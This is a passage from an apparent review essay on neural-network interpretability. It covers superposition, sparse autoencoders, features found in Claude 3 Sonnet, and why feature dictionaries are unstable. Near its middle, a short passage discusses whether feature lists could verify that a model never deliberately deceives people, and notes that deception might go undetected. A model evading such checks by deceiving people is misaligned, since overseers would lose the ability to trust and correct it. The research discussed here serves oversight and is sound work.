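The rectifier can make an extra feature worth storing because it removes negative interference. Without it, the loss from interference always outweighs the gain from storing the feature. When a feature is active alone, the rectifier sets any negative readings it gives its neighbours to zero, so they do no harm. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

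Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features, including feature i. In the colour example, each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension. A feature in an opposed pair gets ½, and one in a pentagon gets ⅖. When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the values clustered around fractions like these. As they varied the rarity or importance of features in other networks, the best arrangement sometimes changed abruptly from one shape to another.

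The networks placed features that tend to occur together at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With still less room, the network merged two such features into a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. So even in these experiments, the directions a network learns don't always match the list of features in its data.

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposed features, and further experiments show that networks can compute with them as well as store them. None of these experiments shows that a language model's activity consists of features, because Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves when they generated the data. The researchers say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks, and they are least confident about the geometric shapes.

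In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage et al. found it hard to define a feature. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude anything a network discovers before we do. They settled for now on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, a definition they admit is slightly circular. It also defines the parts of an actual network by reference to a larger one that nobody may ever train. A unit for dogs in the larger network would be a reason to look for a dog direction in the smaller one, but we would still have to show that the smaller network has it and uses it.

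### Rotation and superposition

Polysemantic units don't prove that features are in superposition. The two invented neurons that respond to moving, coloured dots are both polysemantic, but the direction for motion, (1, 1), is at right angles to the direction for colour, (1, −1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we get a code with one unit for motion and one for colour, and lose no information.

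*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a case in which such mixing is useful. A small network can multiply two numbers with units that respond to x + y and x − y, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Someone who examined these units one at a time might call them polysemantic, though there are only two quantities to represent. A network might also represent some features non-linearly, or memorise its data without using any meaningful features. The post's author does not show that any of these possibilities explains polysemantic units in real models, and expects superposition to explain a substantial share of them.

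To exclude rotated codes, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features and not by the responses of the units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt this definition in their survey of the field. A set of features is in superposition if

- each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product isn't zero, and
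- a single decoder can recover the strength of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

The motion and colour directions fail the first condition. A crowd of overlapping directions whose strengths nobody could recover would fail the second.

The second condition allows any decoder, and the choice can matter a lot. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one unit, whose activity is the first feature's strength minus the second's. Each feature is on with probability p. A decoder with rectifiers assigns positive activity to the first feature and negative activity to the second, and fails only when both are on. It accounts for a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent if p is 0.01. The best *linear* decoder, which can only multiply the activity by a number and add a constant, accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are. A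 researcher who searched for one of these features with a linear decoder could easily underestimate how well the layer represents it.

A feature that we can recover need not be a representational part. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The weakest is that the network's activity carries some statistical trace of the feature, and the next is that the feature can be recovered. The strongest is that an account in terms of features predicts what the network does in cases the account wasn't fitted to.

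### How much room there is

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish *linear representation*, in which the activity is a sum of feature directions, from *linear accessibility*, in which a linear decoder can read the features back. Accessibility matters because each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activity, so a single unit can pick out a linearly accessible feature.

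Suppose there are n features, of which at most k are active at once. With a non-linear decoder, a number of units proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. With a linear decoder, Garg and colleagues show that a number proportional to k² log n is enough and that nearly that many are necessary. For a million features with 100 active at once, these formulas give about 900 units for a non-linear decoder and 140,000 for a linear one. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

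Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when the decoder from the toy models, a linear reading followed by a rectifier, correctly identifies which features are active. In a layer of d units that represents n features in suitable directions, it can handle about d/log n active features if they occur at random, and about √d if it has to work for every combination. With 10,000 units and a million features, that is roughly 700 in the random case and 100 in the other, again without constant factors. A network can therefore hold more active features at once if the decoder does not have to work for unusual combinations.

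In principle, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, but only if the number active at once stays small. Elhage and colleagues point out that in their toy models each feature has a fixed chance of being active, so the number active grows with the total number of features. If a million features each have a one in a thousand chance, about a thousand are active at any moment. The number of features a layer can hold therefore grows only in proportion to its size, although a layer can hold more features if each is active less often.

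These results make the hypothesis more plausible by showing that a network has enough room for the features. They take the list of features as given, so they can't show whether a trained network has such a list.

### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, one of the researchers behind the toy models, argues that people use "distributed" for two quite different arrangements. In *composition*, a network represents an object by combining features. In superposition, it stores more items than it has units. Olah borrows an example from Thorpe (1989) about coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 kinds of object, and a network could represent them in at least three ways:

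| Code | Units | How it represents a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| local | 16 | a unit for red circles |
| compositional | 8 | the unit for red and the unit for circles |
| dense | 4 | an arbitrary pattern, such as 0110 |

These codes differ in more than how distributed they are. The compositional code has no superposition because each colour and shape has its own unit, while the dense code isn't compositional, since nothing in the pattern 0110 stands for red.

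Olah thinks the two strategies compete for the same space. Eight features that can occur in any combination need 2⁸ = 256 patterns, which takes eight on–off units. Four units have only 16 patterns, which is enough to represent 16 kinds of object if one is present at a time, but not combinations of them. If 0110 means a red circle and 0011 means a blue square, switching on the units for both gives 0111, which means something else. When features combine only occasionally, a network can use some of the leftover patterns for other features, so it can use both strategies to a limited extent.

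This distinction helps clarify the earlier dispute. A semantic network in which dogs and cats share a node for *has fur* is an example of composition, and its parts are easy to find. Van Gelder's claim that no part of a fully superposed scheme has its own content fits the dense code much better than the compositional one. Most interpretability researchers expect something in between, with features that combine as they do in the compositional code but overlap in activation space.

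In Olah's local code, a linear decoder could detect red by adding up the four units for red objects. The decoder would always be right, even though the network has no feature for red. Reading a property from a layer's activity is therefore not enough to show that a part of the network represents it.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

In a toy model we can read the directions off the weights. In a trained language model we have only the activity, and have to estimate both the directions and how strongly each is active. Most attempts start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states it as an equation:

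a = Az

Here a is the activity an input produces, each column of A is the direction of one feature, and z lists the features' strengths. None of the strengths is negative, and only a few of them, at most K, are above zero for any one input, though the total number of features may be huge.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to approximate this equation. It has one hidden unit for each feature it can learn, usually many more than the layer under study has units. Its *encoder* computes a strength for each feature:

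zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

Its *decoder* rebuilds the activity by adding up directions:

â = c + Σ zᵢuᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions uᵢ and the biases bᵢ and c. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the loss

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖uᵢ‖

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a charge for every active feature, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. It includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the charge with tiny strengths and very long directions. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features are. Researchers work out what each one means afterwards, mainly by looking at the inputs that activate it.

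### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

After researchers had found interpretable features in small models, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the method would work on a commercial one. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity. Many features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65 per cent were dead, which left about 12 million in use.

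The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, including some in Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Its weaker activations are less specific and also occur on other landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

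Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on an attempt to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers increased the feature's activation while the model read correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set the activation to a large negative value on code with an error, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the error.

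A third feature is active on functions that add numbers, even those that do so only by calling another function. The researchers increased this feature's activation while the model read a function that multiplies, and asked what the function would return for 1 and 2. The model answered 3 and said that the function adds its inputs.

These features seem to pass several of the tests for a representational part. We can tell them apart, we can change one and see an effect that fits its supposed content, and in the last example the state misrepresents the code. They also differ from the model's units. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features, no unit in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret on average than randomly chosen units.

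Extreme settings are weaker evidence than they look, though. Raising a feature to ten times its maximum shows what a direction can make the model do, but the direction may not normally have that effect. And the autoencoder's rectifier keeps feature strengths from going below zero, so the negative strength in the experiment with faulty code doesn't correspond to any normal level of the feature.

Another experiment avoids this problem by setting active features to zero. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Two features contributed most to the model predicting "sad" over "happy". One responds to people who want to be alone and the other to sadness. Zero is an ordinary value for a feature, so this experiment is better evidence that the model was using them.

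The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Common concepts were more likely to have a feature than rare ones. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion features in use to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They take the missing boroughs to suggest that the model has many more features than they found.

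### From some features to nothing but features

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that researchers often fail to separate two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The *weak* version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The *strong* version is that all or nearly all of them are, so that a network's activity consists of such features. Smith thinks there is now considerable evidence for the weak version, which Templeton and colleagues' experiments support, but he regards the strong version as much more speculative.

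He identifies a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. This could be false even if the strong version were true. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a simple job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, we could understand that direction only by understanding the procedure it belongs to. We would learn very little from the texts that activate it most strongly.

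The weak version doesn't imply the strong one, because successful examples may not be typical. An autoencoder can return only directions, so its successes are little evidence about whatever else the network contains. The variance that the reconstruction misses might consist of rarer features, or of something that isn't a set of directions.

A larger dictionary may not bring us closer to a complete list either. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder might learn nine features, one for each combination, instead of the six that the network uses. This is partly because of the loss function. Suppose that *red* is the direction (1, 0) and *circle* is (0, 1), so a red circle produces the activity (1, 1). Two separate features, each at strength 1, add a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for red circles,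 pointing along the diagonal, reconstructs the same activity with a penalty of √2λ ≈ 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore lower its loss by learning combinations. At the extreme, it could have one feature for every input in its data, which would reproduce the network's activity perfectly without explaining any of it.

Smith's most general argument comes from Dennett, who accepts the kind of tacit representation that Ramsey dismisses as a mere disposition. A chess player may well represent the board, but if every step in choosing a move required another representation, the process would never end. At some point the player must be able to take a step without one. A network might likewise move its knights correctly because of many small mechanisms, none of which is a feature that represents how knights move.

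His other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. Some state of the program must register the choice, but there may be no state that represents the reasons for it. If so, a list of everything the program explicitly represents will omit much of what explains its play.

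This shows that the strong version doesn't follow from the weak one, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that uses the network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

The missing boroughs show how hard it is to decide. Smith points out that only someone who accepts the strong version has to conclude that the missing features exist. But tacit knowledge doesn't seem to be the best alternative here. Templeton and colleagues searched for these features by giving the model a concept's name and checking which features became active. If the model goes on to treat one borough differently from another, its activity presumably differs too. Perhaps it identifies a borough by a combination of more general features. Templeton and colleagues allow for this, noting that "large non-capital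 city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. That would be composition, which is compatible with the strong version. Other researchers doubt the strong version because autoencoders trained on the same activity can find different features, and because some features seem to be curved.

Whether we need the strong version depends on what we want to do with the features. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list would let researchers establish that a network will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. As Smith points out, this requires every relevant representation to be on the list. The weak version is enough for someone who only wants to find examples of worrying behaviour. If changing a direction reliably makes a model deceive people, that finding holds whatever else the model contains. But a model may still be able to deceive people even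 if a search of 34 million features finds no such direction.

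## Is there one correct way to divide a network's activity into features?

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions whatever network we train it on. The list might reflect how the network is organised, or it might mostly reflect the method. One test is to change something unrelated to the network, such as the size of the autoencoder's dictionary or the random values its training starts from, and see whether the list changes. We will call each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary an *item*, whether or not it matches a feature of the network.

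### Two ways to code four pictures

Suppose a network takes as input pictures that each show one coloured shape, and it has a layer with four units, one each for red, blue, square and circle. Two different dictionaries can rebuild that layer's activity exactly.

| Picture | Activity | Single-property items | Combined items |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | red, square | red square |
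| red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | red, circle | red circle |
| blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | blue, square | blue square |
| blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | blue, circle | blue circle |

Both dictionaries have four items, but each picture activates two items in the single-property dictionary and only one in the combined dictionary. As with the red circle in the previous section, the combined items have the lower penalty, about 1.41λ per picture instead of 2λ. Training therefore favours the combined items, even though the network has a separate unit for each property. A researcher who looked only at the resulting dictionary would conclude that the network has a part for red squares but no part for red.

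With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 20 single-property items and 100 combined ones. An autoencoder with room for 20 items will normally learn the single properties, because 20 combined items would match only a fifth of the pictures. An autoencoder with room for 100 can match every picture with a combined item, which incurs the lower penalty. So two researchers using autoencoders of different sizes could disagree about whether the same network has a feature for red, even if neither made a mistake.

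A *TopK* autoencoder has no penalty. It keeps the k strongest items for each input and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, both dictionaries rebuild all four pictures perfectly and so have the same loss. Which one the autoencoder learns might depend on where training starts.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether something like this happens in language models. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic* (its units don't break down into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would supply such a set, but they had also noticed that items split as dictionaries grow. For example, one item for base64 text, which encodes computer data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary.

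Leask and colleagues tested for completeness by training eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and moving items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added item reduces the error in rebuilding the activity, the smaller dictionary was missing some information. If it increases the error, the item duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. Larger dictionaries contained items of both kinds. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the items with new information reduced the smaller dictionary's squared error by about 10 per cent.

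Trying every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted items by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, they classed an item as new if its similarity to every item in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This rule is rough because it treats similar cases differently. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, but an equal mixture of three has only 0.58, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. The lower error is therefore better evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete than the classification of any single item.

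To test whether the directions in a dictionary were atomic, Shi and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on those directions instead of on the network's activity. The direction for Einstein broke down into items for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They report that the second autoencoder used 2,304 items to describe 49,152 directions, with about four active for each, and accounted for 55 per cent of the directions' variance.

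We would expect this if large dictionaries learn combinations, but it doesn't show that the network itself builds Einstein out of these pieces. The second autoencoder has the same kind of bias as the first, and the test didn't change the network's activity. It is also unclear what an atomic concept would be. Smith asks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* whether *dog* is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and whether *greyhound* is any simpler. Interpretability researchers need to know how a particular network treats dogs and greyhounds, and they can't learn that by analyzing the concepts.

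### The same data and a different starting point

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random *seed*, the number a computer uses to generate an autoencoder's initial weights. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 items. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

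The items in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each item in one dictionary with an item in the other to maximise the average similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave the same pair and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the items in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries with about 131,000 items shared only 30 per cent.

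Some of the items without counterparts were still understandable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each item and then use the description to judge which texts would activate it. Shared items had better descriptions on average, but some unshared items also had good ones. One unshared item was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and judgements based on its description were right for 86.5 per cent of examples. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A single run can therefore miss features that people would understand.

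How much two dictionaries agree depends heavily on the method. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the items in one dictionary had a close match in another trained from a different seed, but these dictionaries had only 3,072 items and used a penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirm that autoencoders with a penalty agree more. In their experiments, agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. The fall counts against the expectation that larger dictionaries will converge on the network's true features.

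High agreement doesn't prove success either. In the example of the coloured shapes, two autoencoders with the same penalty could both learn the combined items, and they would agree perfectly while both missing the network's actual code. Agreement can also come from starting every run with the same initial values. Shi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that seemed unusually stable for this reason, and the advantage disappeared when researchers started the runs independently.

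Low agreement can also hide something that the dictionaries have in common. Imagine that one dictionary has four items along the axes of a four-dimensional space and another has these:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

Every item in one set has a similarity of ½ or −½ to every item in the other, so the two sets share no features by Paulo and Belrose's standard. Yet each set spans the whole space, so if strengths can be negative, each can describe any activity that the other can. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found something similar in trained dictionaries. Items that reappeared across runs carried most of the information relevant to rebuilding the activity and predicting the model's output. The unstable items mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but the groups of dimensions they lay in did reappear.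 So researchers may be able to identify a small region of activation space reliably even when they can't identify the directions within it.

### Controls with random directions and random networks

People can find patterns in almost any direction, so a readable description is weak evidence that an item belongs to the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) with the language model BERT. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along a direction and said whether they saw a pattern. They found one in 80 per cent of cases for single units and 82 per cent for random directions, compared with 14 per cent for random sets of sentences. So the patterns were real, but a direction didn't have to be special to produce them. Sentences that lie close together in activation space tend to be alike, so those at the far end of any direction are likely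 to have something in common.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. They found that automated scores for how interpretable the items the autoencoders produced were did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

A random network could produce interpretable items. For example, if each word has its own input unit and random weights connect these units to a layer, each word produces its own direction in that layer. If the layer is large enough, most of these directions will be nearly at right angles. An autoencoder could find the direction for "Paris", and the description "active on the word Paris" would be exactly right. But the network has only passed on a distinction that was already in its input, without learning anything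 about Paris.

This undermines an argument based only on high scores. It is a weaker objection to features such as the Golden Gate Bridge one in Claude 3 Sonnet, because a feature in a network with random weights would be very unlikely to respond to both text about the bridge and pictures of it.

A related control leaves the network unchanged and restricts the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could hardly move from their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to ordinary autoencoders on several standard tests, including one in which researchers edit items to change a model's output. But Shi and colleagues also cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which a dictionary with frozen directions did much worse when researchers tried to control a specific behaviour by changing only a few items. Such tests are more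 useful here because they depend on having the right directions.

### Echo features

A dictionary could sometimes be accurate and still give a misleading count of features. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) ask how a network that adds up feature directions could represent relations. If the network only adds a direction for *duck* to one for *capybara*, a duck sitting on a capybara produces the same activity as a capybara sitting on a duck.

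One solution is to use a different set of directions for each position. Let the animal on top be (1, 0, 0, 0) for a duck and (0, 1, 0, 0) for a capybara, and let the animal underneath be (0, 0, 1, 0) for a duck and (0, 0, 0, 1) for a capybara. A duck on a capybara is now (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). In general, the network represents the pair as

z = x + Ay

where x describes the thing in the first position, y describes the thing in the second, and the matrix A moves y's features to new directions. If there are m features and A is random, the moved directions will probably be nearly at right angles to the originals. A good autoencoder will then find 2m items, two for each feature. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. A list of three things would produce three copies of each.

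This network has either two features for animals or four, depending on whether we count a duck in two positions once or twice. All four directions exist, and the network needs them all, but a plain list of them would leave out how they are related. We need to know A to see that two of them concern ducks. I don't think any of this is evidence against representational parts.

Echoes could also cause practical problems. A researcher might find that a direction for offensive language in the *previous* word predicts what a model will write, and subtract that direction to make the model more polite. This could fail if the model relies more on the direction for offensive language in the current word. Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as plausible but speculative. They think attention could easily produce echoes, but leave open whether real networks have them.

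### Circles and curves

The days of the week form a cycle, and a network could represent them as seven points on a circle, about 51 degrees apart. Moving forward two days would then mean turning about 103 degrees, whichever day we start from. Two coordinates specify any position on the circle, but neither means much by itself, and any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would work equally well.

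A sparse autoencoder can describe this circle in several ways. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point, but a point halfway between two of them needs both at full strength, for a penalty of 2λ. If each day has its own item, the penalty is only λ, so the dictionary with the lowest penalty has seven separate items. The labels Monday to Sunday fit these items very well, but none of them describes the circle. For something that varies smoothly, such as the time of year, a larger dictionary could always divide the circle into smaller pieces, so the number of items would depend on the size of the dictionary and not on the network.

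Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in real language models. Shi and colleagues report that these were circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 and for days and months in Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues copied only the circular part of the activity from one prompt to another, and this had most of the effect of copying the layer's entire activity. They conclude that the circle is sufficient when the rest of the layer is removed, but they don't claim that the models normally calculate with it. This caution is sensible because GPT-2 has clear circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

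A circle may not be a single feature either. Shi and colleagues describe a rival explanation by Prieto and colleagues (2026), who produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a space with fewer dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence that a model uses a curve. They studied how a language model keeps count of the characters in a line of text. Shi and colleagues report that the model represents the count along a curve in a few dimensions and manipulates that curve to do the task. The autoencoder's items break the curve into separate stretches. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries can also divide the same curve in overlapping ways. For the years in Llama 3.1 8B, most of their dictionaries had some items for the final digit and others for the decade.

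These results are a problem for the idea that features are always single directions, but less of a problem for the idea that networks have representational parts. If researchers can find a curve in a model's activity and change the model's count by moving the activity along it, the curve meets the requirements for a part that carries content.

### When the true features can be recovered

Mathematicians call the features behind some data *identifiable* if the data leave only one possible set of features, apart from unimportant differences such as their order. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that a network's features can be identifiable even when they are in superposition. They start from variables z that describe the world, such as whether an elephant is present. These produce data x, such as a picture, and the network turns the data into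 activity y:

x = g(z) and y = f(x)

Both steps may be very complicated. But for networks trained to classify their inputs, Klindt and colleagues say that the two steps together must be linear, so that y = Az for some matrix A, if

- no information about the variables is lost along the way,
- every variable matters for the network's task, and
- training has reached the best possible solution.

This gives the features only up to a linear transformation, which still allows different sets of directions. Klindt and colleagues choose between them using results about sparse signals. If only a few variables are active at once and A doesn't map different combinations of them to overly similar activity, only one sufficiently sparse z could have produced the observed activity.

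Klindt and colleagues show that a vision model's activity for a picture of an elephant, added to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, is close to its activity for a picture of both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat, and of ten further examples. Adding the pictures' pixels did not work this way. This is good evidence for additive structure, though a few examples can't show that the other assumptions hold. They acknowledge that it is controversial to assume that a definite set of variables generates the data.

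The assumptions explain what went wrong with the coloured shapes. Every picture there had a colour and a shape, so a combined item reduced the penalty by 0.59λ for every picture it matched. If red things and squares instead occurred independently, each in a tenth of pictures, only one picture in a hundred would contain both, and an item for the combination would reduce the penalty by an average of 0.006λ per picture. When features are rare and independent, and the dictionary has no spare items, an autoencoder gains much less from learning combinations.

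But many real features aren't independent. For example, whenever the word "short" occurs, so does a word that begins with S. Suppose that a network has perpendicular directions for these two facts. A dictionary with one item for each direction activates both items on "short", for a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary has one item that points along the sum of the two directions, and a second item for words that begin with S, which is inactive on "short". It rebuilds the activity just as well, with a penalty of only 1.41λ.

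Chanin and colleagues, who call this *absorption*, found an example in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. As Shi and colleagues describe it, an item that was active on most words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and an item for the word "short" was active in its place. Removing that second item greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other item didn't have much effect. "Active on words that begin with S" is a natural description of the first item, but it has exceptions that we couldn't have predicted from the description.

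Other mathematical results are mixed. Shi and colleagues cite one proof that a variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers the true features under a particular model of the activity, and another analysis in which ordinary autoencoders recover them only when the features are extremely sparse. They point out that such a guarantee applies to a language model only if it meets the guarantee's assumptions, and that a recognisable label on an item doesn't show that it does.

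### Networks that share features but look different

Superposition can also make two networks seem less similar than they are. Researchers often score the similarity of two networks much as Laakso and Cottrell did, by comparing the relations among one network's activity patterns with the relations among the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score depends on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

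If the features' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the score for a large set of inputs is approximately

Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²))

where G₁ and G₂ are tables of the dot products between the feature directions in each network. Tr(G₁G₂) means that we multiply the corresponding entries of the two tables and add up the results.

Two networks might each represent red, green and blue with two units. In one, red and green point in opposite directions and blue is perpendicular to both. In the other, red and blue are opposites and green is perpendicular to both. Each network's table has three ones on its diagonal and two entries of −1 elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places, so the score is 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.6. Yet the networks have the same features, and if only one colour is present at a time, we can tell which it is from either network's activity.

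Two networks with three units each and no superposition might represent different sets of features, one red, green and blue, and the other red, green and yellow. Their tables share two ones out of three, so their score is about 0.67. By this measure, the networks that share only some features look more alike than those that share all of them. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. They also calculate that if two networks store the same features in random directions and have far fewer units than features, the score is close to the number of units divided by the number of features. For 100 units and 1,000 features, it would be about 0.09.

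Ramsey, Stich and Garon claim that networks with different weights may share nothing that would support predictions about all of them. Comparing the networks' raw activity could seem to confirm this even when their features are identical. In further simulations, Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activity, without using the true features, and recovered much of the hidden similarity.

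They report a similar improvement for pairs of trained vision models, but this evidence is weaker because they trained the two autoencoders in each pair together, and part of the loss was the error in rebuilding one model's activity from the other's items. Training therefore adjusted the items to predict the other model, which could raise the similarity even if the models weren't in superposition.

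### No parts, or a poor tool

Dictionaries may be unstable because a network has no representational parts, so an autoencoder has nothing definite to find. Or the network may have such parts, but our tools are not good enough to find them reliably.

Paulo and Belrose use the same network in every run, so the differences between their dictionaries must come from the training of the autoencoders. They attribute these differences to the many *local optima* of the loss, which are solutions that no small change would improve. An autoencoder can settle into any of these, depending on where it starts. This explains the instability but doesn't settle whether one of the solutions is right.

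We can at least check how autoencoders behave when we know the right answer. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that used artificial data made from two features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 random items had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two items. Absorption also occurs with just two perpendicular features and no superposition. So the loss can cause splitting and missing features, and we can't infer from them that a network has no parts.

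This doesn't show that there is one correct list of features either. Someone who believes in such a list can blame every disagreement on the tool, which would make the belief compatible with any result. To avoid this, they would need to say what a better tool should achieve. It should recover known features in artificial networks, give similar answers from independent starting points, and stop changing its answers once the dictionary is large enough. If carefully designed methods kept failing on language models after succeeding on artificial networks, it would become much more plausible that no such list exists.

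A network could also have parts without there being a unique list of them. Paulo and Belrose think we should look for useful ways of dividing up activation space. Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical units exist, recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This is reasonable advice about tools, but it leaves open whether a useful division corresponds to anything the network does. A description in terms of "red" and one in terms of "red square" might both predict when a unit will be active, but they differ on whether red squares and red circles produce something in common that the network uses in the same way for both.

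For the network with four units, the answer is clear because we know that it has a unit for red, and we could check whether later layers respond to that unit regardless of shape. For a language model, we have to find out how later layers use the activity, which we can't learn from one layer's activity alone. Changing some directions and curves has specific effects, which supports the claim that they are real parts of particular models. But the current evidence gives little reason to think that any existing dictionary is the correct list of a model's parts, or that there must be only one such list.

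## Can abilities that share the same weights be separated?

The previous section was about a network's activity, but only the weights can store abilities that the network isn't using. Ramsey, Stich and Garon denied that abilities sharing the same weights could act separately. To show that they can, we would have to split the weights into contributions that act separately.

### Two ways to split four weights

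The four-weight network from the first section ended up with the weights (0, 1, 0, 1) after learning to output 1 for a1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and −1 for a2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. Here are two ways to write those weights as a sum:

- by association: (½, ½, ½, ½) + (−½, ½, −½, ½)
- by connection: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1)

There are infinitely many other ways to split the total into two parts, because we can choose any four numbers as the first part and let the second make up the difference. We can't tell from the total which parts were added, just as we can't tell from the number 10 whether someone added 7 and 3 or 6 and 4.

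The network's history favours the split by association, since the learning rule added exactly those two contributions. But a different history could have produced the same weights, and backpropagation makes a great many small changes that may each affect several abilities. It is more useful to look at what each part contributes to the output for each input:

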